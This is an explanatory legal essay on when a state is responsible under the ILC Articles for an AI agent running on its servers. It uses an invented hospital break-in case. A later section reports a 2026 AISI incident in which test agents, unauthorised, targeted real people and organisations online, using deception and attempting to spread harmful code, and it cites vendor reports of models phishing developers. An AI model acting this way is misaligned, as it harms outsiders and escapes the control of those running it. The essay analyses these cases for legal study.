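# State responsibility for an autonomous system on a state's servers that the state says it did not design or control

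## What makes a state responsible, and how a system comes to be on its servers

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state must answer to other states for breaking its obligations, and what it then owes them. The same rules apply to a warship in foreign waters and to a government computer that attacks a hospital abroad. The standard statement of these rules is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which lawyers call the ILC Articles. The International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body of legal experts, completed them in August 2001 after nearly forty years of work.

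An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, acting on other computers without a person approving each step. If such an agent attacks computers in another country from a government's machines, the government may reply that it neither designed nor controlled the agent. Lawyers now have to expect that reply, after AI-assisted operations such as those against Mexican government agencies and Taiwan that Just Security describes. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the injured state is claiming.

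### The two-part test

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 1, every such act makes the state responsible. Courts considered attribution before breach even before the Articles existed. In 1980, when the International Court of Justice judged Iran's responsibility for the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran, it asked first how far the acts counted legally as Iran's, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations. The International Law Commission quoted that passage in its official commentary, which is reprinted in full in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* by Crawford, the Commission's last rapporteur on the subject.

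Here, "attribution" means legal attribution, which is treating conduct as the state's own. In computer security, the word means technical attribution, which is using digital evidence to find out which machines, software and people an operation came from. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) adds political attribution, a government's public statement of blame. It points out that such a statement cannot by itself justify countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful acts by which an injured state may press a responsible state to comply. A server address is technical evidence that identifies a machine, but the machine's owner did not necessarily carry out the operation.

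Under the starting rule on legal attribution, a state is responsible only for the conduct of its organs and of others who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. Its organs are the persons and bodies that form part of it, such as ministries, armies and public agencies. Private people's conduct does not count as the state's merely because they live there or hold its nationality. The Commission wanted to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and to recognise that people also act on their own account. But a state cannot use its internal divisions to avoid responsibility. A ministry's conduct counts as the state's even if the ministry has separate legal personality, accounts and liabilities under domestic law.

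The second condition, breach, depends on rules outside the Articles. The International Law Commission (2001) distinguished primary rules, which set out what states must and must not do, from secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for breaking a primary rule and what follows. It codified only the secondary rules. The Articles do not forbid breaking into a hospital network, so the injured state has to find that prohibition in a treaty or in custom, the unwritten law that binds states because they follow a practice and accept it as law.

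A state can be responsible for an omission as well as for an action, and according to the Commission, states have invoked responsibility for omissions at least as often. Its leading example is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Albania knew, or must have known, of mines in its territorial waters and did nothing to warn other states, and the International Court of Justice held that this was enough to make it responsible.

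The Articles do not generally require fault or damage, although a reader used to domestic law may expect both. Whether either is needed depends on the primary rule. The Genocide Convention, for example, makes intent part of the definition of genocide. But a state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaks the promise by not enacting it, even if no other state can show a loss. So a government cannot answer a claim just by saying "nobody here meant this to happen". It must also show that the particular obligation depends on intention, knowledge or a standard of care. Some obligations do, including the duty to prevent harm.

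The *Note on the structure of articles*, part of a cyber law toolkit from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists a third condition for state responsibility, which is that no recognised excuse, such as force majeure, applies. The note acknowledges that this can also be treated as part of the breach condition.

According to the Commission's commentary, every act of the state requires human conduct, whether by one person or several, but the human act need not be the last step in the chain. A state that wants to disown an AI agent might argue that no human being chose the hospital, but somebody started the agent, let it run, or failed to disconnect it. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that machine autonomy does not change the rules of attribution, because those rules do not depend on whether a human or a machine performed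 the act. Chen and colleagues seem more worried that systems running with little human intervention may obscure the human agency on which responsibility traditionally rests. The two positions are compatible, because Nayak and colleagues mainly have in mind a system that a state organ is known to have fielded, while the harder problem is often to find out who fielded it. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, similarly says that using AI in weapons does not change the two conditions of Article 2 but makes attribution harder to establish.

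### How much weight the ILC Articles carry

The Articles are not a treaty, so no state has ratified them. In 2001 the Commission recommended that the UN General Assembly take note of them and later consider a treaty conference, and the Assembly has not yet decided whether to hold one. The UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* summarizes the debate that the Assembly's legal committee held in October and November 2025. It records a familiar split, with several delegations wanting a convention for legal certainty and others fearing that negotiators would upset a careful balance. The committee adopted a resolution that left the matter open, and the Assembly will return to it in 2028.

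The Articles bind states only to the extent that they reflect customary international law, which they closely match on the points relevant here. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the Articles reflect the customary rules "in many respects", and it called it well established that the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. Chen and colleagues find that Articles 4 to 11, which contain all the rules of attribution, are also widely accepted. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023) lists 453 instances up to January 2022 of international courts, tribunals and other bodies referring to the Articles or the commentary. Chen and colleagues count a further 88 decisions in the UN compilation of April 2025.

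Some governments insist on the qualification "in many respects." In *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, Thornton (2025) said for the United States that certain articles go beyond existing custom. In *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, Reisman (2025) told the same committee for the United Kingdom that the text mixes codification with proposals for developing the law, and that states still differ over how far it is custom. Neither speaker named the articles in question. Both opposed a convention partly because negotiations might make the law less clear, and Thornton described many of the articles as an authoritative guide for attributing wrongful acts. Neither statement would much help a state that denied being bound by Article 2 or Article 4. Such a state might do better to argue that a special rule governs cyber operations, since Article 55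 lets special rules displace the general ones. Chen and colleagues say it is contested whether any such rule exists.

### Developer, operator and host

An AI agent can have a separate developer, operator and host, and a state that says "it was not ours" tends not to distinguish between them. The developer built the system, the operator runs it and sets its task, and the host owns or governs the machines it runs on. One body may fill all three roles, but often it does not. According to Just Security, the American company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it assessed as Chinese and state-sponsored had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets, with eighty to ninety percent of the operation automated. The developer in that case was a private American company, while the operator was allegedly acting on behalf of China.

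The roles of developer and operator can also overlap. The Lieber Institute's workshop report *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) notes that states often acquire AI systems from private companies that continue to service them. An engineer who retrains a model during an operation is doing some of the operator's work.

The phrase "a state's servers" is also imprecise. It may refer to machines the state owns, machines it rents, or machines on its territory. The table lists the usual situations and the first legal question each raises.

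| How the system comes to be there | Host | Operator | First legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public agency runs it on its own machines | The state | A state organ | Was the agency acting in its official capacity? (Articles 4 and 7) |
| A state-owned company runs it | The company | The company | Did the company exercise governmental authority, or act under the state's direction or control? (Articles 5 and 8) |
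| A private tenant runs it on government machines | The state | The tenant | Did the state direct or control the tenant? If not, did it fail to prevent or stop the harm? |
| A private customer runs it in a private data centre on the territory | A private firm, under the state's jurisdiction | The customer | The same, except that the state has no owner's access to the machines |
| A state agency runs it on a rented foreign cloud | A foreign firm, under another state's jurisdiction | A state organ | Can the injured state show who the cloud customer was? |
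| Intruders planted it on government machines | The state | Unknown people | What did the state know, and what could it have done? |

When a state runs an agent on rented cloud servers in another country, investigators who follow the logs will reach the country hosting the servers, whose government may have known nothing about the agent. The state that ran the agent owns none of the hardware. Ownership of the servers is therefore weak evidence of who acted, though it is much better evidence of who could have shut the agent down.

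### An invented case

The following invented case serves as the example throughout. An AI agent runs on servers owned by a ministry of State A. At hour 0, it breaks into a hospital network in State B. At hour 20, B notifies A and supplies the server addresses and logs. A could have isolated the servers by hour 24 but disconnects them only at hour 60. B's losses reach €12 million by hour 24 and €40 million by hour 60. A replies that it neither designed nor controlled the agent.

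The case has three variants:

- **Ministry variant:** the ministry itself runs the agent.
- **Tenant variant:** a private company rents the servers from the ministry and runs the agent on them.
- **Intruder variant:** unknown intruders put the agent on the servers.

The hours and the losses are the same in all three cases. We can assume, without disadvantaging A, that the first half of its reply is true and somebody else built the agent.

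### Two routes to responsibility

B can try to make A responsible in two ways. The first is to claim that the agent's acts are A's own. To do this, B has to connect the people who ran the agent to A through one of the rules of attribution. If B succeeds, a court judges the break-in itself against A's obligations.

B can instead leave open who ran the agent and claim that A failed to prevent or stop the harm. If the claim succeeds, A is responsible only for that failure. Attribution is seldom difficult here, because the officials who failed to act are state organs. The parties will argue about whether A had a duty to act, what it knew, and what it could have done.

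Lawyers have long distinguished a state's responsibility for an act from its responsibility for failing to prevent or respond to it. In 1923 gunmen on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border with Albania. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue and arrest the criminal. The International Law Commission's commentary applies the same reasoning to embassies: the host government is not responsible for the acts of private people who seize one, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it.

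In the proceedings on the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, some states argued that they could not be responsible for the emissions of private companies. The Court again replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate with due diligence, meaning the care a state must take, so the question of attributing the companies' conduct to the state does not arise. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread", but notes that advisory opinions are not binding. The Court was also applying duties to protect the climate system, so its reasoning carries over to servers only if a primary rule requires states to owe each other a comparable duty there.

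The route affects how much B can hope to recover. If the agent's acts are A's acts, the wrong begins at hour 0 and B can claim the whole €40 million. If A merely failed to stop the agent, B's strongest claim is for the €28 million lost after hour 24, when A could have isolated the servers. B might also recover earlier losses if it could prove that A should have secured its machines sooner.

B can rely on the failure to act in all three variants, and it need not choose between that argument and attribution at the outset. In the ministry variant, it will argue attribution first and keep the failure to act as a fallback. In the tenant variant, attribution depends on how closely the state directed the company, and international courts have applied different tests for this. In the intruder variant, B cannot rely on attribution while the intruders remain unknown, because a claimant must identify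 "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State", as the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal put it in a passage that the commentary quotes.

### The two claims inside the denial

Design is not a criterion in any of the rules of attribution, which concern organs, governmental authority, instructions, direction, control and later adoption of the conduct. A therefore cannot block attribution by saying "We did not design it" and suggesting that the agent's acts belong to whoever built it. A ministry that buys an agent and sets it to work is the operator, even if someone else wrote the code. The argument is weaker still against a claim that A failed to act, since that claim already allows that the system may have been somebody else's. Design can matter as evidence. A government that did not build the agent may have had less reason to foresee what it would do, and the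 developer may turn out to share the blame.

The claim "We did not control it" is more serious, but it is ambiguous. It may mean that no state body directed the people who ran the agent. In that sense it is an argument against attribution, and it can succeed in the tenant and intruder variants. It fails in the ministry variant because, as Nayak and colleagues point out, the conduct of a state organ is attributable to the state whether or not the state controlled the particular action.

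A state that says it did not control the system may also mean that nobody could steer the system once it was running. This too is an argument against attributing the system's conduct to the state, but it describes how the system behaved and doesn't establish who started it.

The state may also mean that it was unable to stop the agent. It is then disputing the claim that it failed to act, and the point has real force because, according to the International Court of Justice, a state breaches a duty of this kind only if it fails to take the measures within its power. Whether the state could have stopped the agent is a question of fact about the machines, and in the invented case the facts are against A from hour 24 onwards. The ministry owned the servers and could have cut them off without knowing anything about how the agent worked.

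## Systems operated by the state's own agencies

A state's claim that it did not control the system is weakest when one of its own agencies ran it, because the rule for state organs does not require proof of control. An injured state that blames the government for a private company's system usually has to prove instructions, direction or control. If a ministry ran the system, the injured state has to prove only that the ministry's staff did so as part of their work. Article 4 covers organs, Article 5 covers other bodies that exercise governmental authority, and Article 7 covers people in either who exceed their powers or disobey orders.

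### Organs and bodies with governmental authority

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank and whether it belongs to central or regional government. Even a junior technician in a provincial health authority can make the state responsible. Anyone who is an organ under domestic law counts as one, which usually settles the question, but a government cannot avoid responsibility by withholding that status. Samuli Haataja's chapter on attribution in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), cites the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia as authority that a body in complete dependence on the state is a de facto organ. Complete dependence is hard to prove, but that proof is unnecessary for a ministry or a government laboratory.

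Under Article 5, the conduct of a body outside the state's structure is attributed to the state if the law empowers the body to exercise governmental authority and it is using that authority at the time. The International Law Commission's examples include airlines with immigration powers and private security firms that run prisons. Another is a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. Public funding or a government shareholding is not decisive.

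Haataja takes cyber examples from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study in which international lawyers applied existing law to cyber operations. In one, a state that cannot defend its own networks gives a private company legal authority to defend them by passive means, but the company instead hacks back at an attacker. The lawyers considered this an act of the state, even though the company had exceeded its authority, because the hacking was incidental to the job the state had given it.

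Haataja then adds autonomous software that learns from earlier attacks. A company with legal authority to run an offensive operation releases it, and it spreads to networks in countries that nobody meant to target. He would attribute this to the state, but not if the company added a ransomware feature to make money for itself. In the tenant variant of the invented case, the ministry only rents server space to a company, which gives the company no governmental authority, so Article 5 does not help State B.

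### Officials who exceed their powers

Under Article 7, conduct by a state organ, or by a person or body with governmental authority, remains the state's even when it exceeds that authority or violates instructions, provided the actor was acting in an official capacity. If a government employee ran the agent in that capacity, the government cannot disown the conduct by saying the employee had no permission.

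The usual illustration is the *Caire* case of 1929. Mexican soldiers failed to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. They later took him to their barracks and eventually killed him. Mexico was responsible for the killing even if the soldiers were disobeying orders, because they wore uniforms and used the barracks, and so appeared to be acting for the state. By contrast, an official who takes a bribe for personal profit, without appearing to use any official power, acts privately.

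It is harder to tell official from private conduct when an official acts through a computer, because there is no uniform to see. Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, so that it also disrupts a competitor of the official's family business. He suggests that the servers may identify the conduct as official, as a uniform would, because investigators can recognise infrastructure that a particular state agency is known to use. He thinks an injured state would then usually be entitled to treat the operation as official.

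Article 7 helps a claimant only after the claimant has shown that an official operated the system. Appearances can establish the capacity in which an official acted, but they cannot show that the person was an official, because traffic from outsiders who had broken into the ministry's servers would come from the same machines and look just as official.

A stricter rule may apply to armed forces in wartime. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and some commentators think this covers even their private acts. On that reading, a state could be responsible even if a soldier in its cyber unit used an AI agent for personal gain during a war.

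### Foreign design and unexpected behaviour

When a ministry runs an autonomous system it bought, attribution is the same even if the ministry shows in its defence that a foreign company designed the system or that the system did something nobody at the ministry expected.

Under Article 4, the state is responsible for what the ministry's staff did when they chose the agent, gave it a task and access to a network, and started it. As the previous section explained, attribution does not depend on who designed the agent. If the ministry's own programmers wrote some of the code, that work is also state conduct, but the injured state does not need to rely on it.

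Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a purchase can itself be the wrongful act. When a state organ buys military AI, the purchase is already the state's conduct, and she thinks the state must test the system against its international obligations. Neither technical complexity nor the supplier's secrecy excuses it from asking questions. Her argument rests mainly on the law of armed conflict and human rights law, so it does not automatically extend to a health ministry that buys a coding agent. Still, a government that buys a system without understanding it has made that decision itself.

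Autonomous software behaved in unexpected ways well before current AI agents. In 2016 the United States Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency held a contest in which programs had to protect their own software and attack their rivals' without human help. Haataja recounts that the winner, Mayhem, "often surprised" its developers with its choices of which flaws to repair. He defines autonomy as a system's ability to pursue the goals its operator gave it without needing continual instructions. On that definition, an autonomous system still has an operator, who controls it by setting general goals in advance instead of directing each step.

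Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reaches the same result for weapons that use machine learning. If a state's armed forces launch an attack, the attack is the state's whatever weapon they choose, even if the weapon malfunctions and hits civilians. Gaeta is writing about war, but Article 4 applies to ministries and armies alike, so her reasoning should carry over to an agent that a civilian agency runs.

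An unexpected malfunction does not change whether the system's conduct is attributed to the state, but it may affect other parts of the claim. If the obligation includes intention or knowledge, the malfunction may show that the state did not breach it. In rare cases, the state might also plead force majeure.

### Whether a machine's conduct needs its own rule

Gaeta and Boutin both treat today's systems as tools and find the state's conduct in the decision to use them. They disagree about why that decision is enough, and the disagreement matters for systems that act with less and less human involvement.

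Boutin begins with the Commission's commentary, which refers throughout to the conduct of human beings, alone or in groups. She infers that there must be human conduct and that it must have helped to cause the breach. So she asks, for each kind of system, which person's conduct had a real influence on the outcome:

- If a soldier uses image recognition as a visual aid and can also see the target, the soldier's own conduct is enough.
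- If an air defence system fires automatically once somebody has switched it on, the operator may have only moments to intervene. Boutin therefore looks to the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits.
- If a system recommends targets faster than anyone can check them, the operator's approval may be a formality, and the decision to adopt the system may again be the better basis.

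In all three cases the conduct is attributable to the state. She has doubts about possible future systems that people might come to regard as independent agents, perhaps even sentient ones, because their link to any human conduct might be too weak. She suggests that a court could treat such a system as itself acting under the state's direction or control, within the meaning of Article 8, but she is uneasy about this because it implies that machines can be agents in their own right.

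Gaeta thinks the problem arises only because Boutin has added a requirement of causation that the Articles do not contain. Roberto Ago, the Commission's special rapporteur whose reports shaped the attribution rules, described attribution as a "normative" operation unrelated to natural causality. A state cannot physically act. The law treats a person's conduct as the state's because the person was performing a function of the state. The Commission adopted this view, and in its commentary it rejected "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality" as the basis of attribution.

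She also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an automatic air defence system is a sufficient cause of what the system later does, the decision to deploy a more autonomous one should be sufficient too. She worries about the practical effect as well, because states already disclose little about their military operations and could add that nobody can explain what the software did.

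Gaeta has the better argument on the text of the Articles. The two also disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Boutin concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states and raises her doubt only about systems that nobody has built. But Boutin is right that somebody must have acted. Treating a system as a tool works because a person put it to use. If an agent copied itself onto a ministry's servers from somewhere else and no official ever started it, there would be no act of deployment to attribute to the state. The injured state would have to rely on the ministry's failure to prevent or stop the harm, even if the program were very simple.

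Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, describes a hypothetical automatic defence system guarding a military base in a war zone. Villagers fleeing an attack approach after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. The system misidentifies them as attackers and fires without human approval. Pacholska has no doubt that the shooting is attributable to the state, because the commander is an organ of the state and chose to field the system. Attribution does not require proof that the commander was culpable or physically caused the deaths.

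Pacholska is nevertheless uncomfortable with a rule that always makes the state's responsibility depend on the commander's wrongdoing. Suppose the weapon had passed its legal review and failed in conditions just like those of its tests. Under such a rule, the commander may face disciplinary or criminal charges for something no reasonable person could have foreseen. She therefore proposes that fully autonomous weapons, if anyone ever fields them, should count as agents of the state, and that states should answer for them much as they answer for their organs. By "fully autonomous" she means a system that can change its own rules of operation beyond a fixed framework and that nobody can stop once it engages a target.

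Pacholska bases her legal argument on the word "agent", which the Commission often used in its commentary, usually in the phrase "organs or agents", without defining it. In a 1949 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska sees nothing in that definition that prevents it from applying to objects. The word "person" is an obvious difficulty, and she acknowledges that her proposal concerns what the law should be. She also insists that the proposal would give machines no legal or moral standing of their own.

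The proposal is probably unnecessary. As the previous section explained, a state can break many obligations without anyone being at fault, so a tribunal can hold the state responsible without finding the commander blameworthy. Criminal and military law determine whether the commander faces charges. A state that thinks the result is unfair can pay compensation without disciplining the commander.

Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta's reply to the international law scholar Jaemin Lee, describes Lee's view that nobody can settle state responsibility for AI before deciding what kind of thing AI is. As Gupta reports the argument, AI systems may one day exceed human control so far that they warrant legal personality. It would then be problematic to blame a creator or owner who neither knew about nor controlled what the system did. Lee also suggests that a system to which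 the state has delegated authority might itself count as an "organ" or "entity" under the Articles.

Gupta rejects that suggestion because the Commission used those words to identify the human beings behind an act. In his view, responsibility for an AI system is established through the people who deploy and use it, and where it cannot be established that way, the state may still have broken a duty to prevent the harm. He thinks the existing rules are sufficient because fully autonomous systems do not yet exist, though he accepts that the rules may one day be insufficient. He describes Boutin as absolving the state when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate, but she offers Article 8 as a way to keep the state responsible.

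Lee's doubt has some force for a developer or a host, who may know nothing about what a particular agent is doing, but much less for an operator. A ministry that starts an agent knows that the agent is running and has chosen what it may access, even if the ministry cannot predict each step. The fact that nobody can recall the agent afterwards does not help the ministry either. Stuxnet had to work inside a plant without a network connection, so its makers built everything it needed into its code and could not count on directing it once it arrived. Haataja still treats it as the act of whichever state released it. He thinks attribution would also be possible if states gave software some form of legal personality, because the link to the people who created the software would still be enough.

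### Whether software needs Article 7

Under Article 7, a state can be responsible for a soldier's acts even when the soldier disobeyed orders. Under current law, it is a mistake to compare that soldier to an autonomous system that attacks a hospital after its operator told it to stay inside a test network. Boutin mentions that Article 7 could apply to future systems that count as agents in their own right.

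Article 7 applies to organs and to persons or entities with governmental authority, and a program is none of these. Gaeta adds that the Article extends only the attribution that Articles 4 to 6 provide, and so cannot support Boutin's proposal to combine it with Article 8 to cover a machine that exceeds its instructions. Haataja and Gupta both conclude that the relevant question is whether the official, not the software, exceeded his or her authority.

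Article 7's test also makes little sense for software. The Article exists because officials can also act privately, so the law needs a way to decide which of their acts to attribute to the state. The soldiers who killed Caire could have been acting for themselves. An agent that runs on a ministry's account has no private capacity, so asking whether it was on duty would not help a court decide.

A government's defence that the software disobeyed it fails whether or not Article 7 is applied to the software. If staff run an agent with permission and it ignores its instructions, Article 4 is enough, because running the agent was the ministry's conduct and the attack resulted from it. If an engineer breaks the ministry's rules by giving the agent internet access, Article 7 applies to the engineer. If a tribunal accepted Lee's or Pacholska's idea and treated the software as an organ or agent, the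 natural next step would be to apply Article 7 by analogy, which would make the state responsible despite the software's disobedience.

Nayak and colleagues propose new treaty language under which a state is responsible for harm that an autonomous cyber system causes within the limits of its authorised deployment. The state would avoid responsibility if it proved both that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that the system had scored above a threshold for human control when the state deployed it. The score measures how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system, and how much time it has to intervene.

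Existing rules of attribution contain no such exception, so in this respect the proposal is more generous to states than the present law. It would rarely help a state whose agent had attacked a hospital, because the threshold rises with the likelihood that the target is civilian and reaches 0.98 out of 1 for a wholly civilian one. The best-governed hypothetical system Nayak and colleagues considered scored 0.91. They describe their weights as illustrative, so the numbers are only examples of how the proposal would work and have no legal standing.

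### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, was in much this position in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents targeted real people and organisations on the live internet without AISI's authorisation.

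The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The actions included deception and attempts to spread harmful code, the most serious of which involved a public software project. The attempts failed, staff isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

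Several of the institute's choices bear on attribution. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and turned off filters that the developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell the agents to avoid targeting outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. The institute says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe, but that its design choices enabled that behaviour "to some degree".

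What follows is an application of the rules to these published facts. No court has made these findings.

The institute was a state organ under Article 4 because it was part of a British government department. Its website describes AISI as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 July 2026, three days before the first of the unsanctioned actions, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. The announcement gives no date for the transfer, so it is unclear which department was in charge that week. This makes no difference under Article 4, because both departments belong to the British state. A claimant would therefore not need to rely on Article 5 or the test of complete dependence.

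The staff were also acting in an official capacity, since testing models is the institute's job. Nothing in its account suggests that an employee ignored orders or pursued a private aim, so attribution does not depend on Article 7. The staff had permission to run the agents, and "unsanctioned" refers to what the agents did. Running the agents is therefore attributable to the United Kingdom under Article 4, and on the tool view so are the agents' 19 actions.

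Boutin's stricter approach leads to the same conclusion. She looks for human decisions that contributed to the outcome, and the institute has published a list of them. Pacholska's proposal for fully autonomous systems would not apply, because staff were able to stop the agents. Only Lee's argument might leave room for a denial, because the United Kingdom could truthfully say that it designed neither model and did not foresee what they would do. But it chose the task and the settings and started every run, so it is a poor example of an owner without knowledge or control.

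Whether Article 4 applies depends on who operates the system. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported in the three weeks before the institute's disclosure that their models had broken into real systems during tests. The same two companies made Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Article 4 does not make the companies' own tests acts of the United States, because a private company is not a state organ. To hold the United States responsible for those tests, a government would have to rely on another rule of attribution or on a duty to prevent the harm.

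A state bringing a claim against the United Kingdom would still have to show that the agents' actions breached an obligation owed to it. That would be difficult because the attempts failed and there is no known harm. It is also unclear which state would bring a claim, because the institute did not identify the software project or the locations of the people targeted in its published summary.

Neither the institute's report nor The Record's article mentions a claim by any state, and no tribunal is known to have considered one. The Cabinet Office did not immediately answer when The Record asked whether officials had contacted the police or whether affected parties were considering legal action. The incident can therefore illustrate how the rules apply, but it is not a precedent.

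### The ministry variant

In the ministry variant of the invented case, State A's ministry runs the agent that breaks into the hospital network in State B. The break-in is attributable to A even if A neither designed nor controlled the agent, because the ministry is an organ of the state and its staff started the agent as part of their work. Article 4 requires nothing more. B still has to prove that the ministry operated the agent, which the server addresses alone do not establish, and that the break-in breached an obligation A owed to B.

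A might change its account of the facts once it sees that the general denial will fail. The table, also invented, shows which changes in the facts would help A.

| What A says happened | Rule | Is the break-in A's own act? |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry used an agent that a foreign company had built | Article 4 | Yes |
| The agent ignored an instruction to stay inside the ministry's network | Article 4 | Yes |
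| An employee doing ministry work gave the agent internet access against the ministry's rules | Articles 4 and 7 | Yes |
| A private firm with legal power to defend the ministry's network ran the agent, which struck back at the wrong target | Articles 5 and 7 | Yes, if the firm was using that power |
| An employee secretly used the agent to extort money from the hospital | Articles 4 and 7 | No, unless the employee acted with apparent official authority |

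Only the secret extortion gives A a real argument, and to make it A would have to admit to B that a government employee used government servers to attack a hospital. B could answer, as Haataja might, that an operation from machines known to belong to the ministry appeared to have state authority. If that failed, B could still claim that A did not stop the agent after the warning.

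## Systems operated by companies, contractors or unknown parties

If a company ran the AI agent, a state that says it did not control the agent may have a good defence, because private conduct counts as the state's only in exceptional cases. The main exceptions here are conduct by people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8) and conduct that the state later adopts as its own (Article 11).

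### Instructions, direction and control

The wording of Article 8 leaves some doubt about whether it contains one test or several. In *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility*, Mačák uses the drafting history to argue that it contains three. Ago's 1974 draft covered only people "in fact acting on behalf of" the state, which meant that a state organ had given them a particular task. In 1998 Crawford proposed adding people under the state's "direction and control". The drafting committee then changed "and" to "or" so that claimants would not have to prove both.

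A state gives instructions when it decides on an act and tells a private party to carry it out. In Mačák's example, a government tells a university's IT department to flood a chosen target with traffic until it fails. The instruction must concern the operation in question. Neither a general appeal to patriotic hackers nor a shared goal is enough. The Honker Group, a Chinese hacking collective, has attacked targets in Taiwan, Japan and the United States. Its choice of targets suggests that it shares Beijing's aims, but that alone does not make its attacks attributable to China.

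Instructions need not be detailed. Mačák thinks that a state that gives deliberately vague instructions takes the risk that the recipient will interpret them broadly, provided they show a will to authorise the unlawful conduct. This matters for AI agents because people often give them a goal and leave the method open. An official who tells a contractor to "get the hospital's records by whatever means your system finds" has plainly authorised a break-in without choosing the method.

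Direction is the least developed of the three grounds. Mačák understands it as a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate private party without ordering each act. Threats or payments may be evidence of such a relationship. He suggests direction might describe how the states behind Stuxnet managed outside programmers, who reportedly wrote separate pieces of the code without knowing the whole plan.

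Crawford, however, came to treat direction and control as a single standard, and the Commission's commentary discusses them together. The drafting history better supports Mačák's view, but a claimant probably gains little from the distinction because, on either view, the state's direction must relate to the conduct that caused the harm.

### How much control is enough

The leading case on control concerns the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s with American support. Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for killings and kidnappings that it said the contras had committed. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one contra force, the FDN. A former FDN leader said that CIA officers gave the force orders, including one in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops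 and one a year later to destroy them. The Court accepted that American advisers had either planned a number of contra operations themselves or collaborated closely with the contras in planning them.

This was still not enough to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. The contras could have committed them without American control, so Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. According to the Commission's commentary, the Court attributed the contras' own acts to the United States only in individual instances where the United States had taken part and given directions. The United States remained responsible for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, including its support for the contras.

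Mačák describes effective control as involvement in planning the operations, choosing the targets and providing support throughout. That test may be too easy for claimants to meet, because the Court said that even a preponderant or decisive part in planning and target selection was insufficient in itself, on the evidence it had. An injured state therefore needs evidence that officials commanded the particular operation, not only that they helped to prepare it.

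The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser test in 1999, in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. Some of the charges depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. The appeals chamber held that overall control was enough for an organised armed group. Besides financing and equipping the group, the state had to take part in planning and supervising its military operations. Yugoslavia had done so, which made the conflict international.

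In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice found in 2007 that the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica was genocide. *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide* (Dworkin, 2007) reports that the Court did not find enough evidence that the Bosnian Serb forces who carried it out had acted under the control or at the direction of the Serbian authorities. The Court held Serbia responsible only for its own failures, including not using its influence to prevent the genocide.

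The Court kept the effective control test and rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. The tribunal tried individuals and did not have to decide whether a state was responsible. IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, from the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, reproduces a passage on the control required "for criminal responsibility to arise". The degree of a state's involvement that makes a war international can also differ from the degree that makes the state responsible for a particular massacre. The Court's most important objection was that overall control would make states answer for conduct that was not their own.

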